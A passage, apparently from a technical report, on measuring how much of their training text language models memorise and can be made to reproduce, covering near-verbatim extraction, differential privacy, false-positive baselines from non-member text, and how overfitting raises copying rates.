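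Applying the same tolerance to probabilities is much harder, because a researcher has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable near-copy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Estimating the total by sampling also takes a lot of computation. If the near-copies have a combined probability of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reliably estimating a combined probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples.

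Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, describe a method that takes less compute. It keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations of a prefix. At each step it extends each one with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the final extension, it keeps all 800, discards those more than five edits from the true suffix, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy, because the search may have dropped some near-copies. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

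This narrow search works because the model has few likely alternatives at most points in memorised text. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens must have a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.87, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's most probable token. Probable near-copies therefore tend to stay near the top of the ranking at every step, where beam search will find them.

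For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with probability 0.14, and either the exact suffix or a near-copy with probability at least 0.72. Its greedy continuation was a near-copy, so the standard test, which requires an exact match, would not have counted it as a copy.

Cooper and colleagues also compared four ways of scoring OLMo 2 32B on the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

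| Scoring rule | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

The most permissive rule gives a rate more than four times that of the strictest, with the same weights, passages and prefixes. Rates on Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so guessing can't explain much of the increase. But a passage that barely meets the 0.001 threshold would appear only about once in a thousand attempts, so the 2.57% rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would encounter.

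Some copies that the exact test missed were far more probable than that. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing edits added 1,606 passages to the extractable set, for a total of 4,324. Of the added passages, 1,289 had an exact-match probability of zero, which means that at least one token of the training text was outside the model's 40 most probable choices. One of these had a near-verbatim probability of 0.777, and its near-copy differed from the training text only by a space after a dash. An extra space doesn't make a passage original, so the near-verbatim rate is probably the better measure for questions about copyright or privacy.

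### Google's figure for VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training sequence can influence the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. Google tested roughly a million training samples, spread evenly across the data sources, by prompting the model with a 50-token prefix and comparing its output with the 50-token suffix that followed in the training text. It detected no exact matches and no approximate matches within an edit distance of 10%, though such a result depends heavily on which passages are tested. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all had detectable rates. The description of the test doesn't name the decoding rule, but greedy decoding is usual.

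Finding no extractable passages in a random sample of a million is strong evidence about typical passages in the training data, because a sample of that size would probably have included one if more than about three in a million were extractable. The result is much weaker evidence about text that occurs many times. The privacy guarantee covers each 1,024-token sequence separately, so it treats two copies of a sequence as different items.

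In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly and 12.7% within the 10% tolerance. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on a similar mixture without differential privacy, scored 10.9% and 17.1%. When Diwan and colleagues sampled five continuations for each prefix and kept the closest, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. Its exact rate was 4.3% with one attempt and a 75-token suffix.

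Nobody outside Google can confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but one of the completions was the second half of a cryptographic hash, whose effectively random characters a model could hardly guess. The difference from Google's result of zero is also larger than one might expect from sampling alone. If only 22 of Google's million samples had been as extractable as these passages, the test would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one approximate match. Either Google's sample contained almost no text of this kind, or the tests differed in some other way. Together, the two results suggest that differential privacy reduced memorisation without eliminating it, although a reader who saw only Google's figure could easily conclude that none remained.

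Google's other recent reports, *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), follow the same procedure but are harder to use because they show the rates only on charts with a logarithmic scale. The Gemini 2.5 test used more than 700,000 documents. According to the Gemma 3 report, approximate matches were on average roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so a rate for those models could be misread by more than a factor of ten if it is quoted without its matching tolerance.

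### Why prompted and unprompted rates are not comparable

A prompted test measures the share of training passages that a model can continue, while a test of free writing measures the share of the model's output that matches the training text. Either share can be high while the other is low.

A model's prompted rate can be much lower or higher than its unprompted rate. A model trained on a million passages might be able to recite only one of them, a software licence, but add it to 5% of its outputs. Its prompted rate would be 0.0001%, and its unprompted rate about 5%. Another model might continue 5% of its training passages when given their openings, but never write any of them in response to an ordinary request. It would have a prompted rate of 5% and an unprompted rate of zero.

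Prompting is the better way to find out what someone who already has part of a text could extract from a model. It also lets researchers test the same passages on several checkpoints, so changes in the rate can't come from changes in the topics the model generates. The results are a poor guide to ordinary use, because few users type 50 exact tokens from a training document. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant, rarely produced memorised code in normal use, and mostly did so when given long excerpts very similar to its training data.

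Free generation is closer to what users see and can catch copying from passages that nobody thought to test, but it can miss a memorised telephone number if no request calls for one. The verse-level rate of 8.70% for the smaller German GPT2 model therefore doesn't measure the share of its training verses that the model could recite. That share could be much higher or lower, and measuring it would require a prompted test.

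A fair comparison of copying under ordinary prompts and under training prefixes has to apply the same matching rule to the same kind of output. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* makes this comparison with a propensity score, which divides the rate under ordinary prompts by the sum of the two rates. If a model copied in 1% of its responses to ordinary prompts and 3% of its responses to prefixes, the score would be 0.25. A score of 0.5 would mean that it copied equally often in both settings.

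## How much of a measured rate would appear without memorisation?

A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it. If the prefix is "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a model that has never seen the document will probably still continue with the right days. Stock phrases and very short suffixes cause the same problem, so a measured rate includes some matches that would have occurred without memorisation. Researchers can estimate how many by running the same test on non-members, which are comparable texts from outside the training data. The model can't have memorised these, so the share it reproduces is a baseline rate of false positives.

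In an extreme case, the entire measured rate would appear without memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues put passages into the prompt and asked an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat them. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training, because it was copying from the prompt.

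The problem is harder to spot in a test that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024. They count a text as memorised if a search finds a prompt, shorter than the text itself, that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly looser criterion, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model's training. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but passing this test does not establish that.

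### Wikipedia passages from before and after training

In their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and the model continued each prefix by greedy decoding. The researchers call this a matched comparison because the two groups should differ only in whether the model trained on them.

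| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Difference | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points | 5% |

At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 377 of the training passages and 91 of the later ones. The floor is slightly above 91 in 5,000 because the formula adds one to both numbers to allow for the limited sample size. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one later passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the true floor is probably below 0.04%.

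Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the training rate and call the result the calibrated memorisation rate. At 10 tokens it is 5.70%, so testing only training passages would overstate the evidence for memorisation by about a third. The subtraction doesn't identify which of the 377 matches were predictable, and the calibrated rate is only a lower bound on what the model has memorised.

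A test can be poor even when the two rates differ widely. With one-token suffixes, the model got 65% of training passages and 58% of later ones right. The difference peaked at about 10 percentage points with three-token suffixes, but the model still got about 22% of later passages right. A correct three-token continuation is therefore very weak evidence that the model has memorised that passage.

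### Setting a threshold from the non-members

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so its floor is whatever it turns out to be. If researchers instead measure the probability of each suffix, they can decide how many false positives to accept and set the threshold accordingly. Cooper and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Measure the probability of the true suffix for each of the 5,000 non-members.
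2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.
3. Multiply that rate by 5,001 and round down, which gives 5, and use the fifth-highest non-member probability as the threshold.
4. Count a training passage as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold.

Suppose a new passage is another non-member, drawn in the same way as the first 5,000. It is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, and it passes only if it ranks in the top five. The chance of that is 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%, whatever the distribution of the probabilities. This is an average over all the samples of non-members the researchers might have drawn. The true rate for any one sample can be higher, but it is at most 0.18% for 95% of samples.

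With this rule, the probability threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and about 0.000009 for 50-token suffixes. Short suffixes are so easy to guess that one from a training passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a very high probability. The raw greedy rate was ten times as high for 10-token suffixes as for 50-token ones, but when both tests had the same false-positive rate, the calibrated rates were 1.06% for 10 tokens and 2.64% for 50.

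The method depends heavily on the choice of non-members. A manual check found that 12 of the 5,000 later passages contained text from before the cutoff, and ten were at the top of the ranking. At the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest non-member probability, removing the 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Contamination of this kind hides memorisation, but a poor match between the two groups can exaggerate it. For example, entries from 2024 may describe people and events that the model has never read about. If that makes these entries harder to predict than older ones, the floor will be too low. A report should therefore give the floor and describe how the researchers chose and checked their non-members.

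### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues use a different procedure to measure how much of a single book a model has memorised, which they call a census because it covers the whole book instead of a sample. They paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors, then measured the probability of every 50-token suffix in overlapping windows across both books in each pair. They rounded the highest probability in the later book up to a power of ten and used it as the memorisation threshold for the earlier one.

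Quotations in the later books had to be removed first. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. A single passage like that could push the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorisation in the earlier book.

These results are for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each percentage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix above the threshold.

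| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Above the threshold | At least 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

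The model also trained on *Killer Instinct*, but only one window from it passed the threshold, so the method doesn't label every older book as memorised. However, the method relies on one later book per author and lacks a false-positive rate like the one for Wikipedia. Passages just above the threshold are therefore weaker evidence, but most of the memorised text is far above it.

A suffix that barely passes the threshold of 10⁻²¹ for *The Da Vinci Code* would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the threshold and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. For *The Da Vinci Code*, a limit of 100,000 attempts reduces the share from 68.5% to the 12.3% mentioned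 earlier, or to 18.7% with up to five token edits allowed.

That limit applies to random sampling, and other methods can extract text beyond it. A beam search using about as much compute as 20 samples recovered word-for-word passages that sampling would probably miss even after 100,000 attempts, and these passages made up 1.8% of the book.

### Deleting passages and training again

Another way to find out whether a model needed to see a passage to complete it is to remove the passage from the training data and train the model again. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. When prompted with the first 25 tokens of each document, it reproduced the next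 25 exactly in 151,598 cases.

Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of the passages. They repeated the experiment with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages.

| Text deleted | Training tokens kept | Deleted passages still completed |
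|---|---|---|
| Exact copies (50 tokens) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the surviving completions to near-duplicates (copies with small differences) and to predictable patterns. One deleted passage came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, but copies with different punctuation and capitalisation were still in the data. Another was an advertisement for custom essays that recurred with different essay titles. After the strictest filter, most of what the model could still complete was text such as multiplication tables and alphabetical lists. Each search for near-duplicates took a lot of computation, so the researchers checked only a few passages, but they found near-duplicates of every one.

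They conclude that shared n-grams are a poor way to define whether a text was in the training data. To show this, they created as many as 2,000 corrupted copies of each of several new texts, for example by replacing about half the tokens at random. After brief training on such copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the original texts word for word.

Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates should count as members, because the model has seen their content. On this view, a model that recites the Sixth Amendment after training on slightly different copies has memorised it, so the 40% is not a false-positive rate. The filter results support this view, since completions fell to about 1% as the researchers removed more near-copies. Cooper and colleagues also argue that a problem with one test doesn't undermine another test calibrated against proper non-members.

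However, the disagreement is narrower than their reply suggests. They present the deletion study as claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, but Liu and colleagues identified the near-duplicates themselves and criticised n-gram definitions. Liu's slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), reproduce a draft of the paper that still calls completion strong evidence that a text was in the training data.

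The harder problem is deciding how similar two texts must be to count as near-duplicates. Suppose a model completes an essay advertisement that differs from a training text only in its title. The completion is memorisation if the advertisement counts as a member of the training set, but raises the false-positive floor if it counts as a non-member. Any reported floor therefore depends on how much difference between near-duplicates is tolerated, and the report should state that tolerance.

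The 40% also shouldn't be applied to other memorisation rates. It is a share of the passages that the first model could already complete, and the suffixes had only 25 tokens. The paper reports a repeat with 50-token suffixes, but its table lists the same four percentages as the original experiment against different filters. This looks like a copying error, so the repeat adds little evidence.

### Comparing one suffix after many prefixes

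*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) avoids the search for non-members by changing the prefix. It divides the probability the model gives a suffix after its own prefix by the average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If a suffix has a probability of 0.5 after its own prefix and 0.25 on average after the others, the ratio is only 2, and the suffix is probably common. If the average is one in a million, the ratio is 500,000, and the model associates the suffix with that prefix.

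For the largest Llama and OPT models the researchers tested, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorised were common in this sense. About 40% of a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data were also common. The researchers checked the ratio on 50 passages against a measure that needs more computation, because it compares models trained with and without each passage, and found a correlation of 0.71.

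The 55–90% can include memorised text, so it is not a minimum false-positive rate, and subtracting it from a published memorisation rate would be wrong. For example, a model might memorise a software licence from thousands of copies and produce it after many different prefixes. The ratio could then classify the licence as common text, even though the model would never have produced it without training on it.

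### A floor for lines of verse

A single verse is often about as short as the 10-token suffixes in the Wikipedia experiment, so verse-level rates particularly need an estimate of how many matches would appear without memorisation. The 24% from that experiment can't serve as this estimate, because searching generated poems for similar lines is a different test. The stricter threshold that Chen and colleagues set for single verses reduces chance matches, but we can't infer from it how many remain.

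They kept no separate test set because they didn't need held-out human poems to generate or evaluate text. But they held out 28,205 German and 20,186 English quatrains to decide when to stop training, and these could be used to estimate the rate that would appear without memorisation. The two checks below are this report's suggestions and were not part of their study.

The simpler check is to score the held-out human verses against the training verses, using the same similarity measure and the same threshold of 0.9. The share that match is a baseline for how often poets' lines resemble lines in the training set when no model is involved. The German set would provide 112,820 verses, enough to measure a baseline of around 1% to within roughly 0.1 percentage points. If the baseline were 1%, the smaller GPT2 model's rate of 8.70% would still be good evidence of copying, but the German ByGPT5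 models' rates of 0.68–1.30% would not.

The held-out set should consist of whole poems. If one stanza of a poem is in the training set and another is held out, a refrain they share will produce a match and inflate the floor. Poems that appear in more than one anthology cause the same problem.

A model may also write more conventional lines than poets do, and so match more training verses by chance. To allow for this, a researcher could compare the model's verses with the held-out quatrains and with an equal number of randomly chosen training quatrains. The numbers must be equal because a larger collection gives more chances of a match. If 1% of the generated verses matched the training sample and 0.2% matched the held-out sample, about a fifth of the matches with the training sample could be coincidence. The researcher couldn't subtract the 0.2% from the published 8.70%, because that figure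 comes from a search of the whole training set.

### Why each checkpoint needs its own floor

The floor from human verses stays the same throughout training because calculating it doesn't involve a model. Floors that depend on a model's output or probabilities can change, because training also affects how well the model predicts text it has never seen.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) separates memorisation from learning the grammar by tracking how well a model predicts training strings and held-out strings from a known grammar. If both become easier to predict, the model is learning the grammar. Complete knowledge of the grammar accounts for 14.51 bits per string, so any further improvement on the training strings must come from memorisation. A held-out score from early in training would be the wrong baseline for a later checkpoint,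 because the model may have learned much more of the grammar by then.

The book census similarly shows that thresholds from the same text can vary widely between models. The threshold from *The Message* was 10⁻²⁴ for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 10⁻³⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter version, though these are separate models rather than checkpoints of one model.

The floor could rise while a model is still learning the language, then fall once overfitting makes the model worse at predicting new text. Suppose the measured rate rises from 3% to 6% between two checkpoints while the floor falls from 1.5% to 1%. The measured rate has doubled, but the calibrated rate, which is the measured rate minus the floor, has more than tripled, from 1.5% to 5%. Researchers have to test the same members and non-members at both checkpoints to detect this.

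## Why does overfitting raise the measured rate?

As a model overfits, its loss on the training text keeps falling. The probability that it reproduces a training passage depends exponentially on that loss, so a modest fall can turn a passage the model would almost never reproduce into one it reproduces most of the time. The amount of text the model must reproduce correctly in a memorisation test largely determines how soon the test detects the change.

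### From loss to the probability of a copy

Suppose a model has a mean loss of L per token on a suffix of m tokens, measured with teacher forcing after the true prefix. The logarithms of the token probabilities then add up to −mL, so the probability of sampling the whole suffix is

p = e^(−mL)

This is the same p that probabilistic extraction measures, expressed in terms of loss. The table gives its value for an 8-token line of verse and for the usual 50-token suffix.

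| Mean loss per token | Typical probability per token | 8-token verse | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.0003 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Lowering the mean loss by 0.1 multiplies the probability of an m-token sequence by e^(0.1m), whatever the starting loss. The factor is 2.2 for the 8-token verse and about 148 for the 50-token suffix. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* counts a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a mean loss of 0.138. An 8-token verse reaches the same probability at a mean loss of 0.86.

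These losses are far below the averages that developers usually see. In the invented training run at the start, average training loss was 2.60 at the best checkpoint and 1.35 at epoch 8, after four epochs of overfitting. A 50-token suffix with a loss of 1.35 per token has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, so nobody would ever see the model reproduce an average passage, even at epoch 8.

Some passages have a much lower loss than the average. If half the passages had a loss of 0.05 and the other half 2.65, the average would be 1.35, but the model would produce each suffix in the low-loss half about 8% of the time. The memorisation rate therefore depends on how many passages have a very low loss, and further training increases that number.

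### When greedy decoding has to copy

Greedy decoding always reproduces a suffix once every true token has a probability above one half, given the true tokens before it. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so no other token can be as likely as the true one, and greedy decoding picks it. The text so far then still matches the training passage, so the same argument applies to each later token in the suffix.

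A true token can also rank first with a probability below one-half, such as 0.3, if every alternative is less likely. So the one-half condition guarantees a copy but isn't necessary for one.

Greedy decoding is guaranteed to copy a suffix when every token has a probability above 0.5, but sampling can still have almost no chance of producing it. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.51, the mean loss is 0.67 and greedy decoding copies the suffix every time, but sampling produces it with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Greedy decoding can also fail on a suffix that sampling has a substantial chance of producing. In the Pythia 12B passage from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding failed because a single token ranked second, although the suffix had a 16.2% probability under sampling and a mean loss of only about 0.04.

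If a model gives a whole suffix a probability above one half, every token in it must also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will copy the suffix. This requires a mean loss below 0.014 per token for a 50-token suffix, or below 0.087 for an 8-token suffix. At higher mean losses, whether greedy decoding copies the suffix depends on how the loss is spread over the tokens.

Overfitting pushes more training tokens past the one-half mark because it concentrates probability on single tokens. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took pretrained models and trained them for 20 more epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. On other texts, the average probability Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely next token rose from 48% to 74%, and its perplexity rose from 13 to 103. The overfitted model often gave high probability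 to the wrong token, which is how validation loss can rise while training loss falls towards zero.

### How each metric responds

The exact-match rate on long suffixes rises late and abruptly as the loss falls. When the per-token loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of a 50-token copy reaches only 0.7%, so a developer who samples one continuation per passage would see almost no copies. When the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the probability rises to 61%. Under greedy decoding, a single passage also switches abruptly from failure to success, when its last badly predicted token becomes the model's top prediction. The rate over a whole test set rises more smoothly because different passages switch at different times.

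Partial matches rise more gradually than exact ones as the loss falls. If a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens the same probability, it samples an average of 1.5 tokens correctly before its first mistake at a loss of 0.5. The average is 4.5 at a loss of 0.2, 9.4 at 0.1, 18 at 0.05 and 39 at 0.01. A count of matching 5-grams would therefore start to detect copying at losses where the exact 50-token match rate is still zero. These averages understate the overlap in practice, since a model can return to the passage after a mistake.

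The measured rate also rises earlier in training if the test allows a few edits. If a model always returned to the passage after a wrong token and its mistakes were independent, then at a loss of 0.1 per token it would write a 50-token suffix with at most five wrong tokens about 66% of the time, compared with 0.7% for an exact copy. Real models often fail to return to the passage after a mistake, so the true gap is smaller, but copying can still appear to start at quite different points in the same run under a tolerant test and an exact one.

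Slack and Al Moubayed observed this sort of early rise when they scored samples for partial n-gram matches after each epoch of fine-tuning. When they adapted models to new subject areas, samples memorised in the early epochs showed a large increase in partial matches before the models reproduced them verbatim. But in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, partial scores fell for the samples it memorised in later epochs, so a low partial score doesn't guarantee that a sample is safe.

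The copying rate rises first for short units and levels off first for them too. At a loss of 0.05, an 8-token verse already has a 67% chance of being copied, so its rate can rise by at most another 33 percentage points. If the loss then falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability rises from 92% to 99% for the verse, but from 61% to 95% for the 50-token suffix. Someone tracking only verses might think copying had levelled off while the model was still getting much better at reciting long passages.

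The same arithmetic helps explain how a poetry model can copy single verses but no quatrains. At a loss of 0.1, the model would reproduce a given 8-token verse 45% of the time and a quatrain of four such verses (32 tokens) 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although they tested free writing, where a model can also combine lines from different poems.

### Real memorisation or greater predictability?

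A model could get better at completing its training passages just because it has got better at that kind of text. Overfitting is evidence against this explanation, because rising validation loss means the model is getting worse, on average, at comparable new text. A better test is to directly compare results on the same kind of text with and without training on it.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, used a language model to write news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, so no existing model could have been trained on them. They trained several Llama and Gemma models on some of the documents and held back others about the same events and in the same styles. Only 5% of each batch was fiction and the rest was ordinary web text, but training repeated the fictional documents many times.

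As validation loss fell and then rose, the models completed the last 50 tokens of more and more of the training documents, and the strongest models eventually completed all of them. The completion rate on held-out documents stayed close to zero throughout, so the rise in the rate on training documents was almost entirely due to memorisation. This might not hold for short units such as verses, which are easier to guess.

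Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a text's counterfactual memorisation as the average performance on that text of models trained with it, minus the average for models trained without it. They measure performance as the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is correct, given the true tokens before it. If models trained with a news report average 60% on it and models trained without it average 35%, the report's score is 0.25.

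Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of a collection of about two million documents. About 100 of the models had trained on any given document and 300 had not, so the same 400 models provided scores for the whole collection. They did this for three collections, one of which, RealNews, consists of news articles. Comparing two models that differ in only one document would have required a separate pair of models for every document, and the results would have been too noisy because two training runs always differ somewhat by chance.

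The models were small, with about 112 million parameters, and trained for 60 epochs. They began to overfit at around epoch 5, when accuracy on held-out text started to fall. By the end, the RealNews models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in held-out ones.

Memorisation grew with the number of epochs. For about 59% of the RealNews documents, the score rose consistently across all the epochs the researchers examined. They found no document whose score fell by more than noise or early instability could explain. Only 0.5% of the documents never scored above 0.1, so training on a document almost always left some trace. But 85% never scored above 0.2. An exact-match test would miss most of this memorisation, because a model that gets about half of a document's tokens right is unlikely to recite 50 in a row.

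Like the ratio Tiwari and colleagues proposed, counterfactual memorisation can miss heavily repeated text such as a software licence. It does so because models trained without one copy have still seen the others. The score is useful for checking whether a rise is real, but it can't replace a copying rate.

Training 400 models is also impractical at the size of current systems. *TRAP* (2026) describes a version that needs only two models, each trained on a different half of the data. The difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the effect of including a text, but it is noisy because it includes chance variation from a single split and one pair of training runs.

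### The comparison itself changes during overfitting

The baseline for a counterfactual score changes during training, as a false-positive floor does, so the score can rise even if the model has not learned the text any better. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a text's loss in a model that never trained on it falls at first, then rises as the model memorises other texts. Their counterfactual score is the difference between the text's losses without and with training on it, divided by the loss without that training.

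Suppose a model trained on a text has a loss of 0.5 on it at both epoch 5 and epoch 10. A model that was not trained on the text has a loss of 1.0 on it at epoch 5 and 1.5 at epoch 10. The counterfactual score rises from 0.50 to 0.67, although the first model predicts the text equally well at both epochs.

Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose a measure called contextual memorisation, which compares the text's loss with the lowest loss it reaches at any epoch when it is left out of the training data. That lowest loss is 1.0 here, and the score stays at 0.50. The contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score, and memorisation never starts earlier on the contextual measure than on the counterfactual one.

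The same effect could explain part of the rise that Zhang and colleagues measured, since accuracy on held-out text was falling after epoch 5. It is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because models at that stage are also still fitting their training documents more closely. The closer fit is the part that matters for judging what a model could recite.

The choice of comparison can reverse the order in which a model appears to memorise its training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on strings from an artificial language and followed three that occurred with different frequencies. Under a fixed loss threshold of 0.2, which measures how easily the model produces a string, the model memorised the most frequent string at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures, which assess how much that ease depends on having trained on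 the string, gave the opposite order. The model could predict the frequent string well from patterns it shared with other strings, so its loss had to fall much further before these measures counted it as memorised.

### Free writing can behave differently

Overfitting can greatly raise the prompted rate without greatly increasing copying in ordinary output, because a model that writes freely may never produce the prefixes used as prompts.

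For example, when the models that Carlsson and colleagues overfitted continued passages that were not in their training data, fewer than 2% of the resulting texts shared a run of more than 10 tokens with the 2,000 training passages. Copying had still increased. For Llama 3.1 8B, the longest shared run averaged 5.8 tokens per text, compared with 4.0 before the extra training, and the longest run in any text rose from 7 tokens to 37.

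The prompted rate for the same models was probably very high. Given the prefix, a model with a training loss as low as 0.01 would reproduce a typical 50-token suffix from those 2,000 passages about 61% of the time.

Human judges preferred the overfitted models' text under greedy decoding, where the original models tended to repeat themselves. For 256-token texts, they rated Llama 3.1 8B's continuation at least as good as the human-written one 26% of the time before overfitting and 43% after.

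An earlier study, *Flexible and Creative Chinese Poetry Generation Using Neural Memory* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite result for quality. It trained a small network from scratch on 58,000 Chinese quatrains. Training loss fell almost to zero, but validation loss stopped improving after one iteration. The model from that iteration wrote reasonable poems, while the overfitted model wrote "meaningless" ones that didn't resemble plausible sequences of characters.

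The researchers asked 34 experts to compare poems from the two models. The experts preferred the less-trained model 59% of the time for following the rules of tone and rhyme, and 68–70% of the time for fluency, consistency of theme and scene, and aesthetic innovation. The researchers had expected the overfitted model to do better on innovation, but the experts mostly regarded its surprises as nonsense.

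A model can reach near-zero training loss and still write nonsense. During training, the network always received the true preceding characters, and it learned to continue those sequences almost perfectly. When it wrote a poem from new topic words, its first few characters could form a sequence that appeared in no training poem, and it had learned little about how to continue from there. Zhang, Feng and colleagues give a similar explanation, that small differences in the input lead an overfitted model to very different outputs. They didn't measure copying, so the poems may well have contained fragments of training verse. But nonsense of this kind is unlikely to match many whole lines, so a verse-level rate could stay low or fall while the model overfits.

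Gopinath and Sivanesan did find copying in their classical Tamil study, where they also trained models from scratch on very little text. They read five commentaries generated for verses outside the training data and found long phrases copied exactly from the training commentaries, often from commentaries on unrelated verses. Four of the five began with the same phrase, although the verses were different. For couplets from another work, the output averaged 102 words and shared no words with the couplets.

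The study doesn't establish how much of this copying was due to overfitting. The researchers attribute the low final training loss to memorisation, but they had gone back to the epoch-4 checkpoint of the model that overfitted, and they didn't compare the amount of copying at different epochs. The final loss of 1.86 is also too high to explain recitation of typical text, since a 10-word phrase with that loss has a probability of less than one in a hundred million. The copied phrases must have been much easier to predict than average, probably because commentators often reused the same formulas. The study does show that a model trained repeatedly on so few examples can reuse stock phrases from them.

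### What a higher rate can be credited to

A rise in a prompted rate during overfitting usually reflects a real change in the model, because its weights now make more of the training text recoverable. But the size of the rise depends on the test. If the loss on a set of passages falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the sampled copying rate for 50-token suffixes rises twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8%, while the rate for 8-token verses rises from 45% to 67%. Both pairs of figures could come from two checkpoints of one training run, but a reader who saw them reported for two different models could easily attribute the difference to architecture, number of parameters or data.

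Data and size do affect the measured rate when the amount of training is fixed. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources. They used the standard 50-token test and excluded sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning. For Pythia 1.4B, the rate ranged from 0.015% on general web text to 4.59% on the Enron emails, about 300 times as high. They suggest that much of the memorisation in emails and chat logs comes from duplicated and templated text.

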